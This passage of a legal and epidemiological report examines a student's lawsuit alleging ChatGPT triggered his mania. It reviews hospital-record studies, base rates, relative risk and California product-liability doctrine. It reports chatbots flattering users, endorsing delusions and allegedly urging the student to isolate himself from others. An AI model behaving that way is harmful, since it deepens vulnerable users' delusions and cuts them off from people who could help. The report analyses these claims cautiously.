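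Pierre and colleagues mention one earlier report with a much more direct link, in which a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is toxic and can cause psychosis by itself.

Reviews of this literature can make the evidence look larger than it is. For example, the table of "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as Case 21 and another review as Case 22. In a separate review, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's flattery and errors. The theory is sensible, and they call it provisional.

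### Reviews of hospital records

Researchers get a less selective sample by searching a whole hospital's records. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a team searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and kept the patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports 73 such patients. Three people read the notes and judged that 28 patients had AI psychosis and 17 had used AI without any apparent effect. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having talked to a chatbot.

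The team then sorted the cases by the part the chatbot had played, using four categories. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous, who proposed the same four with two colleagues, explains them in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026):

- As a catalyst, the chatbot triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it.
- As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history.
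- As a co-author, it develops a story with the user and encourages risky actions.
- As an object, it is what the delusion is about.

DeCruise's lawyers describe a catalyst case. The Vanderbilt team rated 18 of the 28 cases (64.3%) as amplifier cases, but 17 of the 28 people (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, so at least seven people were in both groups. By Torous's definition, an amplifier case requires a history of psychosis or delusions, so the raters were probably also using the term for first episodes that had already begun. They might well have rated DeCruise's case as an amplifier case.

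First episodes were significantly more common among the 28 than among the other patients. This could mean that people are most open to a chatbot's influence when their beliefs are still forming, which would fit DeCruise's case. Age could also explain the difference, because young people use chatbots more and are more likely to be having a first episode. Doctors also tend to ask new patients more about the weeks before the episode.

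The team also noted that most cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular caused them. More than half of the search period came after the release, and ChatGPT gained a great many users during that period. Only 53.6% of the 28 records matched on the word "ChatGPT".

In a larger search, a Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened through chatbot use, most often with stronger delusions. Futurism reported that 181 notes mentioned chatbots. Some patients had used them in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

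The 38 cases are probably an undercount, since doctors rarely asked about chatbots and patients may not have mentioned them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, called them "the tip of the iceberg". He had predicted the problem in 2023, so he was testing his own theory. But he said the study did not prove a causal link. Because everyone in it was already a psychiatric patient, it is better evidence about people like Lines and Jacquez than about a student with no known psychiatric history.

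Torous treats psychosis, and after reading the news he expected a wave of such patients, but it never came. He considers catalyst cases "very rare" and warns that press accounts often leave out family history and other medical details. His experience is evidence against a large effect on ordinary users, but it can't exclude a serious effect on a few. Suppose 5% of young adults used chatbots very heavily and this doubled their risk of a first manic episode. Hospitals would see only about 5% more first episodes in that age group, and no doctor would notice that in her own clinic.

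### Studies of chat logs

Some researchers have studied users' conversations directly. Moore and colleagues tested models with logs from 18 people who had identified themselves as harmed, so it is unsurprising that the logs were full of replies endorsing delusions. Without logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, researchers cannot tell whether such replies are more common before a breakdown.

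Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are preparing a study that could provide better evidence about cause. López González writes in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that they will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. That would let them check whether the chatbot's replies changed before the first symptoms recorded in the medical notes. They have not yet reported any results.

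### OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin put this at 560,000 people, which implies 800 million weekly users. They were still using the estimate in June 2026.

The figure of more than half a million people a week does not mean that ChatGPT made any of them ill. Psychotic and bipolar disorders are common enough that any product with 800 million users will have millions of users with one. If 0.5% of ChatGPT's users had such a disorder and one in seven of them showed signs of it in a given week, 0.07% of all users would show signs that week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

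The estimate also depends on software that scans conversations for signs of illness. If it wrongly flagged even one healthy user in 2,000, such as a novelist writing a character who hears voices, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week. It could also miss ill people who write calmly. Multiplying 560,000 by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will show signs week after week.

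By coincidence, the 38 Danish patients are also 0.07% of the 54,000 whose records the researchers searched. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes described apparent harm from a chatbot, whereas OpenAI's is the share of all users who seemed unwell in one week, whatever the reason.

Estimating a causal effect would require comparing groups of users. For instance, OpenAI has the data to check whether signs of mania became more common among users who received the flattering April 2025 update a day before others did. The result might be unclear, though, because the rollout took only two days.

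### Four explanations of one illness

Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, calls the link between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem. He told López González about a patient who takes a lot of showers when he is becoming manic, though the showers don't cause the mania. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom, or it could trigger an illness, or it could make an illness that would have happened anyway start sooner or become more severe.

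For DeCruise this gives four possible explanations, each of which would leave different traces in his records.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT caused an illness he would never otherwise have had | No family history or early signs, grand replies before any change in him, and no further episodes for many years |
| ChatGPT brought on an episode in someone predisposed to it | A family history or earlier mild episodes, but normal sleep and ordinary messages until ChatGPT's tone changed |
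| ChatGPT worsened an episode that had already begun | Symptoms first, then a sharper decline after particular replies or long sessions |
| He used ChatGPT heavily because he was becoming manic | Lost sleep and a jump in messages before any grand replies, and a decline that continued when he was offline |

The order of events is the most useful evidence, and it has to be accurate to within days. If DeCruise wore a sports watch for training, it could supplement his message times, because many sports watches record sleep. It would be hard to claim that mania had produced the conversation if he was sleeping eight hours a night when ChatGPT first told him to withdraw from people, but if he was already sleeping only four, OpenAI would have a good argument that he was ill first.

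What happened when he stopped using ChatGPT could also help identify the cause, just as doctors often test a suspected side effect by withdrawing the drug and seeing whether the patient improves. But people in hospital usually lose access to their phones, start medication and get some sleep at the same time, and any of those could explain a recovery. Jacquez's case is more informative because the chatbot changed while he was at home. He began to doubt his delusions in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and answered him differently. But he was also reading press reports about similar cases around then, and he had been through several weeks of treatment that spring.

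The top two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart in a single patient. No blood test or scan can show who is predisposed to bipolar disorder, and many patients have no close relative with the illness. If DeCruise went 20 years without another episode, that would suggest he had needed an unusual trigger, but his lawsuit will be over before then.

Several of these explanations could also be true at once. A student may start to sleep badly for ordinary reasons and feel unusually inspired. He writes to ChatGPT late at night, it tells him the inspiration is a calling, and he stays up until dawn to hear more. The lost sleep makes him more manic, and he writes more. In that case the illness came first, but the chatbot still did serious harm. Irwin's message counts and the London patient's sleepless week would both fit this pattern.

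Given DeCruise's bipolar diagnosis, the claim that ChatGPT created the whole illness in someone with no predisposition is the least likely of the four. The other three are all plausible from what is publicly known, but they have very different consequences for OpenAI. Only his chat logs and medical records could do much to distinguish them.

### First episodes that would have happened anyway

Bipolar disorder can begin at any age, but it most often begins between the mid-teens and the mid-twenties, which includes the college years. Young adults are also among the most enthusiastic users of ChatGPT, so some students will have a first manic episode while using it heavily, whether or not ChatGPT contributes to it.

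Surveys suggest that a little under 1% of people develop bipolar I, the form with full mania, at some point in their lives. If the figure is 0.8% and a third of first episodes come in the seven years from 18 to 24, then about 38 in 100,000 people in that age group have a first episode each year (0.8% ÷ 3 ÷ 7).

The United States has about 30 million people aged 18 to 24. If half of them use ChatGPT regularly, the first episodes to expect among them by coincidence are:

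15,000,000 × 38/100,000 = 5,700 a year

That is about 475 a month. So even if chatbots had no effect, several hundred young Americans who used ChatGPT would have had a first manic episode in April 2025, the month when DeCruise's lawyers say the chatbot changed. Studies that count only people who reach a psychiatric service find far fewer cases. At an incidence of 10 in 100,000, the total would be 1,500 a year, or 125 a month.

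Most of those people would not have a story like DeCruise's, but if one in 100 had been using ChatGPT as a spiritual guide or therapist, there would be between 15 and 57 such cases each year in this age group alone. By July 2026, there were a little over two dozen known lawsuits from users of all ages. Enough people could therefore have had both a first episode and a long, intimate chat history by chance to account for the lawsuits.

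This doesn't mean DeCruise's illness was a coincidence. The calculation counts everyone who would have fallen ill anyway, including people whom a chatbot then made worse. Coincidence may explain why a student became manic in the same month as a software update, but it can't explain why ChatGPT told him to keep away from people, if it did.

### Relative risk

To find out whether chatbots add to these expected cases, researchers would have to compare people who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't. The usual measure is relative risk (RR), the rate of illness in the exposed group divided by the rate in the unexposed group. An RR of 1 means the two rates are equal.

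Suppose 40 in every 100,000 light users have a first manic episode in a year, and 120 in every 100,000 heavy users do. The RR is 3. If the two groups are alike in every other way, 40 of the 120 heavy users would have fallen ill regardless, and the other 80 are extra cases due to heavy use. Those 80 make up two-thirds of the 120. In general, the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is:

(RR − 1) / RR

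| Relative risk | Share of exposed cases due to the exposure |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

When the relative risk (RR) is above 2, more than half of the cases among heavy users are extra cases, meaning ones that would not have occurred without heavy use. This matters in a civil case because the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If heavy use more than doubled the risk, and nothing else were known about DeCruise, his illness would more likely than not be one of the extra cases.

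A relative risk is an average over a group, so whatever else is known about DeCruise could raise or lower the probability in his case. A family history of the illness might make his case weaker than the average heavy user's, while logs in which the chatbot's tone changed first would make it stronger.

The formula can also underestimate harm. If heavy chatbot use never created a new case but brought every case forward by two years, heavy and light users would have the same number of first episodes over a lifetime. The RR would be 1 and the formula would give a share of zero, even though each heavy user who fell ill would have lost two healthy years. And if ChatGPT worsened an episode that had already begun, counting first episodes would miss the harm. Researchers would need to compare how long people stayed in hospital or how severe their symptoms became.

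Studies can just as easily overstate the risk from chatbots. Lonely people and people who sleep badly may use chatbots more and also face a higher risk of illness. Early mania can make someone a heavy user, which would produce a high relative risk even if chatbots were harmless. A careful study would measure use at least several weeks before the first symptoms and compare people with similar sleep, drug use and family history.

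No published study appears to have estimated the relative risk of psychosis or mania among chatbot users. The Vanderbilt and Danish teams counted patients who were already ill and had no comparison group of healthy users. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest mechanisms but "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis".

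The study would have to be large, but not impossibly so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, researchers would need about 65 first manic episodes across two equal groups. If the yearly rates were 40 in 100,000 for light users and 80 in 100,000 for heavy users, they would have to follow roughly 55,000 people in each group for a year. The main obstacle is that OpenAI has the data on how much people use ChatGPT and how it responds, while hospitals and insurers have the data on who becomes manic, and nobody has yet combined the two.

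## What the court has to decide and how far the case has gone

A jury could decide for DeCruise without a study of that kind. Jurors would hear about one student's use of ChatGPT and his illness, and he would win if nine of the twelve thought his account more likely true than not. Before that, a judge has to decide whether the law gives him a claim and whether his medical experts have enough evidence to testify.

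### The likely claims

DeCruise's lawyers have probably pleaded several claims on the same facts, as lawyers for other ChatGPT users have. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists seven. Four of them allege a design defect or a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, while negligence requires proof that it was careless. Lines also alleges unfair competition and negligent undertaking, which means taking on the job of protecting someone and doing it badly.

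DeCruise was studying in Georgia, so the court may first have to decide which state's law applies. It will probably be California's, because OpenAI is based there, its terms of use specify California law, and plaintiffs from other states have also relied on it.

### What ordinary users expect

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff needs to win on only one. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's benefits do not outweigh its risks. Both tests come from the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts testified that the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied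 that the ground was too steep for the loader and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape. The jury sided with the manufacturer, but the court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had defined a defect wrongly.

A judge must first decide whether the consumer test suits the product, according to *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California. Courts reserve the test for dangers people can judge from everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's Supreme Court gave the example of a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. Drivers know this should not happen, but they have no idea how well a car's frame should hold up in a particular kind of crash.

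The alleged advice to withdraw from people fits this test best. Jurors don't need an engineer to explain that an app used for training plans and Bible verses shouldn't tell a student to keep away from everyone he knows. Many jurors will also have used ChatGPT. In the memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's order, the lawyers who petitioned to group the lawsuits put its weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025.

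OpenAI could reply that the danger is medical, because ordinary people cannot say how much agreement might push someone into mania. That answers a claim about flattery in general well, but not a claim about isolation. The instruction's notes also cite a ruling that a plaintiff may use the consumer test even if he needs experts to prove what caused his injury.

The choice of test would greatly affect the trial. If the judge allowed only the consumer test, OpenAI could not defend the design by calling experts on its benefits, and DeCruise could not use scientists' knowledge of the danger to show what users expected. His own surprise would count for little, because the test concerns what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* notes that judges choose between the tests case by case and that appeal courts usually defer to their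 choice.

### Risk against benefit, and a safer ChatGPT

The second test favours plaintiffs by placing most of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. DeCruise would have to show that ChatGPT's design helped cause his injury. OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. *Pietrone v. American Honda Motor Co* (1987) involved a motorcycle whose open rear wheel turned close to the passenger's foot pegs. Once the evidence showed that this feature was a cause of the injury, Honda had to justify it.

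The court in that case quoted five factors from *Barker*, and there is some evidence on each of them here.

| Factor | DeCruise's best evidence | OpenAI's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the danger | A week in hospital and a diagnosis that usually lasts for life | Most flattery does no lasting harm |
| Likelihood of harm | Other users received very similar messages before or during breakdowns | No study has measured any added risk |
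| Feasibility of a safer design | OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within days | The model it restored still had faults, and GPT-5 wasn't ready until August |
| Cost of the safer design | OpenAI added several safeguards within months | Safeguards for long conversations take time to build and test |
| Drawbacks of the safer design | A chatbot can be friendly without telling anyone to give up his friends | Many users disliked GPT-5, and some say GPT-4o's warmth helped them |

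A tiny risk can still matter in a product this popular. If GPT-4o's design had brought on a breakdown in one in 100,000 of the 67.7 million American users, about 677 people would have had one. OpenAI could fairly reply that even a small benefit to each of the others adds up to a great deal. But the jury would have to weigh the benefits of the flattery, not those of ChatGPT as a whole, because a model that didn't flatter students could still help them with chemistry.

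DeCruise's lawyers therefore need an alternative that leaves most of ChatGPT unchanged. The simplest would be to train the model never to present withdrawal from other people as a route to God or to recovery. Someone with a violent partner should still get advice to leave, so the model would have to distinguish leaving one harmful person from withdrawing from everyone. That seems feasible, since language models already make finer distinctions.

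A second alternative would be to leave users' thumbs-up ratings out of training. OpenAI had trained models without them before its late April update, so it can hardly argue that this was impossible. But the earlier models flattered people too, and if most of the damaging messages came from GG, the model that OpenAI restored, this change alone would not have prevented them. A third alternative would be to keep what DeCruise said about his trauma out of the context for unrelated chats, which would help only if his logs show that ChatGPT's memory brought it into them.

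OpenAI could also have gone back to an older model. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo encouraged delusions less often than GPT-4o, but it rarely discouraged users who talked of harming themselves or others, so a jury might not consider the older model safer. The law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, expects courts to weigh an alleged defect in a chatbot against what the fix would do to the product.

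No programmer wrote the sentences DeCruise complains of, which creates a more technical difficulty. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the usual argument about alternative designs may not fit systems like ChatGPT. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why a model chooses certain words. But DeCruise doesn't need to identify a faulty line of code, because OpenAI chose the training signals, pre-release tests and memory feature. It could measure how often the model flattered people before and after changing any of them.

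The strict liability design claim could also help DeCruise by letting a jury hear about the safeguards OpenAI added after he fell ill. California's evidence code bars plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this bar does not apply to strict liability.

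### Failure to warn

A failure-to-warn claim looks easier, because OpenAI could have added a warning without changing the model. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), DeCruise would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science generally accepted at the time. He would also have to prove that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in his harm.

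In April 2025 there was little scientific evidence that chatbots could contribute to delusions. Østergaard had raised the possibility two years earlier, but in an editorial, which doesn't show that the field generally accepted it. DeCruise's lawyers would do better to argue that OpenAI knew of the risk, starting with the strange emails that its leaders received in March. They would have to be exact about what the company knew. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* covers a 2026 ruling on Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user who killed his mother and then himself. Judge Richard Seeborg wrote that a company's knowledge that a user might hurt himself may differ from its knowledge that he might hurt someone else. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have known that ChatGPT flattered people without knowing that it could contribute to psychosis.

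OpenAI has argued in a Florida case that it could not have known what a mass shooter at Florida State University planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker against DeCruise, because he was both the customer and the injured person, and any signs that he was losing touch with reality may have been in his messages to ChatGPT.

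The duty to warn also lasts as long as people use a product, according to a medical device ruling quoted in the notes to the instruction. If the dangerous conversations continued into June or July 2025, DeCruise could rely on everything OpenAI had learned by then, including what it said publicly in May about sycophancy and mental health.

The hardest part would be proving that a warning would have helped. A manufacturer is not liable if the injury would have happened anyway, and ChatGPT already displayed a notice that it could make mistakes. Experiments have had mixed results. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user was much safer when it knew the chatbot might be flattering it, but Cheng and colleagues' volunteers were no better protected when they knew that an AI had written the reply. A general notice at sign-up would probably not have helped DeCruise, who had opened his account two years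 earlier. A message in the chat would have been more likely to help if it had appeared the first time the conversation turned to his special destiny.

### Negligence

To prove negligence under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, DeCruise would have to show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly and that its carelessness was a substantial factor in his harm. Under *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, jurors would weigh what the company knew or should have known about the likely harm against the burden of preventing it. According to the notes to that instruction, this standard includes testing, so a company can't defend itself by saying it never looked for the harm.

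OpenAI's own records fit this claim well. Testing for sycophancy before release would have cost very little compared with training the model, and a competitor had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI also released the late-April update even though some expert testers felt that something was off. But if DeCruise's trouble began before 24 April or came mainly from another version, proving that OpenAI released that update carelessly would not help him. He needs evidence that OpenAI was careless with the model that wrote the harmful messages.

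### A substantial factor

DeCruise must prove causation for whichever claims survive. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), something is a substantial factor in causing harm if a reasonable person would say it contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. In a case like this, it is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

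The cause must also be OpenAI's wrongful conduct, not just the use of its product. If DeCruise became manic because ChatGPT kept him up late by repeatedly promising him the next tier, the defect may have caused his illness, but not if he would have stayed up just as late with a blunter chatbot.

DeCruise doesn't have to rule out every other explanation, but if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant. Courts require expert testimony when the cause of an injury is beyond common experience, as the onset of bipolar disorder surely is. He would lose if his expert testified only that ChatGPT "could have" triggered the episode.

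OpenAI will probably try to keep those experts out of court. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court told judges to exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. The petitioning lawyers called such challenges "virtually inevitable" from both sides. There is no published study of relative risk, so DeCruise's psychiatrist would have to rely on case reports, the experiments and the order of events in DeCruise's records. A judge might find the decision close, and the medical evidence looks like a bigger threat to his case than any of the legal defences.

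### If DeCruise was already vulnerable

If DeCruise had an inherited tendency to bipolar disorder, that would not excuse OpenAI under California law. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025), jurors must compensate him fully for any harm OpenAI wrongfully caused, even if the same messages would not have harmed a healthy person. Lawyers call this the eggshell plaintiff rule, after the textbook example of someone with an unusually thin skull.

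The rule applies only after DeCruise has proved that OpenAI committed a wrong and that the wrong caused his injury. It doesn't make one person's bad reaction proof of a defective design, and it doesn't help a plaintiff who would have fallen ill that month anyway.

Plaintiff Magazine's *The eggshell plaintiff* quotes a related jury instruction for plaintiffs who were already ill. Jurors must compensate them for a condition that the defendant's conduct "made worse", but only for the worsening. If DeCruise would have lost one month to a manic episode without ChatGPT and lost five with it, he could recover for only the additional four.

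The difference could be worth a great deal of money. If jurors found that DeCruise was well until ChatGPT set off his illness, they could award damages for years of treatment and lost earnings. OpenAI would then argue that he would have had his first episode within a year or two anyway, so it should pay only for the healthy time he lost. His family history would matter more to that argument than to the question of fault.

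Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), OpenAI also can't escape liability for negligence by pointing to another cause, such as exam stress or lost sleep, if its own negligence was a substantial factor too.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

In its filings in the grouped cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", as National Law Review notes. Strict liability applies to products, so if OpenAI is right, DeCruise could not rely on the two design tests, the shift in the burden of proof or, probably, the evidence of later repairs.

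The California ruling that most helps OpenAI is the Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). Young people had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that addictive features had harmed them. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products under product liability law and rejected those claims. She allowed a general negligence claim to continue, along with a claim that Meta had concealed the dangers. Earlier that year, another California judge had decided that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

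*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) reached the opposite result. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Anne Conway, the federal judge in Florida, treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. In 2023, a federal court in California had taken a position between these two in another group of social media cases, considering each feature separately.

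None of these rulings binds the San Francisco judge. *Garcia* involved the most similar technology, but it was a Florida case. The parties agreed to settle it in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it. Older cases also make it hard to treat words as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

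DeCruise's lawyers can answer that ChatGPT, unlike a book, allegedly used what he had told it to write messages for him alone. They should focus on its memory, training and missing safeguards more than on any single sentence it wrote. They should also plead ordinary negligence separately. Kuhl allowed that claim after rejecting the negligence claims tied to product design and warnings, so it is the most likely to survive if OpenAI wins this argument.

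### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. OpenAI has already raised this defence in another case, citing the law in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents.

Section 230 is a weak defense here. The law forbids treating a provider as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", and nobody else wrote the messages DeCruise quotes. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranged other people's writing and DeCruise's own prompts. But Kuhl's ruling lists earlier cases in which providers were liable for their own speech. It also explains that the protection covers only claims about decisions to publish other people's content. That excludes a claim that OpenAI trained a model badly.

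### The First Amendment

The constitutional defence is stronger. The petitioning lawyers expected OpenAI to raise it in a demurrer, an early challenge to whether the claims are valid in law. Character Technologies used it in *Garcia*, arguing that the case resembled earlier, dismissed suits over music, films, television and video games (quoted in a George Mason University presentation, 2026). Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which left the question open.

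DeCruise's complaint is unusually vulnerable to this defence because it is largely about what the messages meant, and they were religious. A court that held OpenAI liable for telling a man that God had a purpose for him would be close to judging a religious statement. American courts try hard to avoid that, since preachers regularly say the same thing.

DeCruise's lawyers can again point to ChatGPT's design. Kuhl held that the First Amendment did not bar the negligence claim against the social media companies, and she stressed that the plaintiffs had blamed the platforms' features for their injuries. A claim that ChatGPT kept DeCruise talking while he went without sleep and never suggested a doctor would probably survive on the same grounds, but one that it compared him to Jesus might not.

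### Misuse and the terms of use

In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI blamed the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed to terms that barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or from bypassing its safeguards. It also cited a clause in which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk.

Most of these arguments would not work against DeCruise. He is an adult, and nothing in the public account suggests that he was trying to harm himself or get around a safeguard. Asking a chatbot about scripture or an old trauma is foreseeable, because millions of people do it. In California, misuse completely defeats a strict liability claim only if the manufacturer proves that it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. Courts there have long refused to let manufacturers use contract terms to escape strict liability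 for personal injuries.

OpenAI could still argue that DeCruise was partly to blame, perhaps because a bright student should have known better than to believe a chatbot about God. But the more ill he was, the less sense it makes to blame him for poor judgement. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the judge reduces a negligent plaintiff's damages by his share of responsibility, and a similar rule applies to strict liability. If jurors set DeCruise's losses at $1 million and his share at 20%, he would receive $800,000.

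OpenAI's US consumer terms could also hurt DeCruise because they contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator unless the user opted out in time. There is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked the clause against him.

### No proof of cause, and blaming the machine

In the Raine case, OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It will almost certainly make a similar argument about DeCruise, and it should, because his diagnosis has several possible explanations.

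OpenAI probably can't defend itself by arguing that ChatGPT caused the harm autonomously. A California law in force since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from using that defence. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI hasn't tried it. The law still allows the company to dispute causation, to argue that nobody could have predicted such messages, and to argue that others were at fault. DeCruise sued after the law took effect, but his chats took place before then, so OpenAI might argue that the law doesn't apply to his case.

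### How the lawsuits came together

On 14 November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs asked the state's courts to put eight ChatGPT lawsuits before one judge. In their memorandum, they estimated that the cases would need sworn interviews with at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and terabytes of records. They also argued that separate judges might reach conflicting decisions on the same legal questions, since no such case had gone to trial. In December the Judicial Council, which runs the state's court system, assigned a judge to consider the request, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026).

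That judge, Stephen Murphy, heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it in a written order on 3 February. By then the list had grown by four cases, including DeCruise's. OpenAI and Altman supported the petition. Coordination would spare them from answering the same questions in several courts. They later tried unsuccessfully to have Seeborg pause the federal Soelberg case in favour of the state proceedings.

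Two plaintiffs objected: Adam Raine's father Matthew and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Soelberg's mother. The Raine case was the oldest of the twelve, so the family had the most to lose by waiting for the others.

Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. Lawyers still had to discuss outstanding requests for evidence in good faith, but they could not file motions about them or challenge the complaints. The proceeding's official name is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431.

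Press counts of the cases differ. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases the day before the written order. The extra case was probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which the petitioners had listed in a spreadsheet. Murphy left it out because he had no sign that they had given proper notice of it. Farivar's figure of 11, in his article on DeCruise, covered known lawsuits over mental health breakdowns, not cases in the proceeding. Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an "initial batch" of ten in March.

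| Source | Date | Number of cases | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioning lawyers | 14 November 2025 | 8 | Cases they asked to group |
| Daily Journal | 2 February 2026 | 13 | Cases after the hearing, probably with Knowlton's |
| Superior Court of California | 3 February 2026 | 12 | Cases named in the order |
| Farivar | 19 February 2026 | 11 | Known lawsuits over breakdowns |
| Mealey's | 12 March 2026 | 10 | First batch approved by the Judicial Council |

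DeCruise's case was probably one of the ten. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, a notice from lawyers for several plaintiffs, lists San Diego among the counties whose cases the Judicial Council had grouped, and his was the only San Diego case in Murphy's order.

DeCruise's lawsuit remains separate under coordination, and a jury would still have to decide what happened to him. But he now shares a judge, and most of the evidence from OpenAI, with plaintiffs whose cases are very different from his, including several about suicides.

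### Where the case stands

The proceeding is now before Judge Ethan Schulman. In August 2026 he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Schulman warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't. These lawyers will decide most questions about shared evidence and arguments, so DeCruise's own lawyer may have little control over the early stages. MLex describes Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI, but there is no sign that DeCruise has sued Microsoft.

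Murphy's pause was to last only until a trial judge took over, so it should have ended by then, though Schulman may have set his own limits. The August order is the latest reported step in the proceeding. No master complaint (a shared document setting out the plaintiffs' common allegations), demurrer, test trial date or settlement has been reported, nor has any later filing specific to DeCruise. The court's docket may contain filings that the press has not covered.

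Plaintiffs are still filing new lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix counted five new complaints from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026, in addition to those from the eight states, though not all of them concern mental health.

The social media cases give an idea of what may come next. The plaintiffs there filed a 300-page master complaint in May 2023, with short forms for the facts specific to each family. The companies challenged it using three of those families as examples. Kuhl ruled on the challenge that October, letting a claim survive if any of the alleged facts could support it. The first trial began in early 2026, more than two years after the ruling. If the ChatGPT cases move at the same speed, and DeCruise's is not among the first chosen for trial, a jury may not hear his account until 2029 or later.
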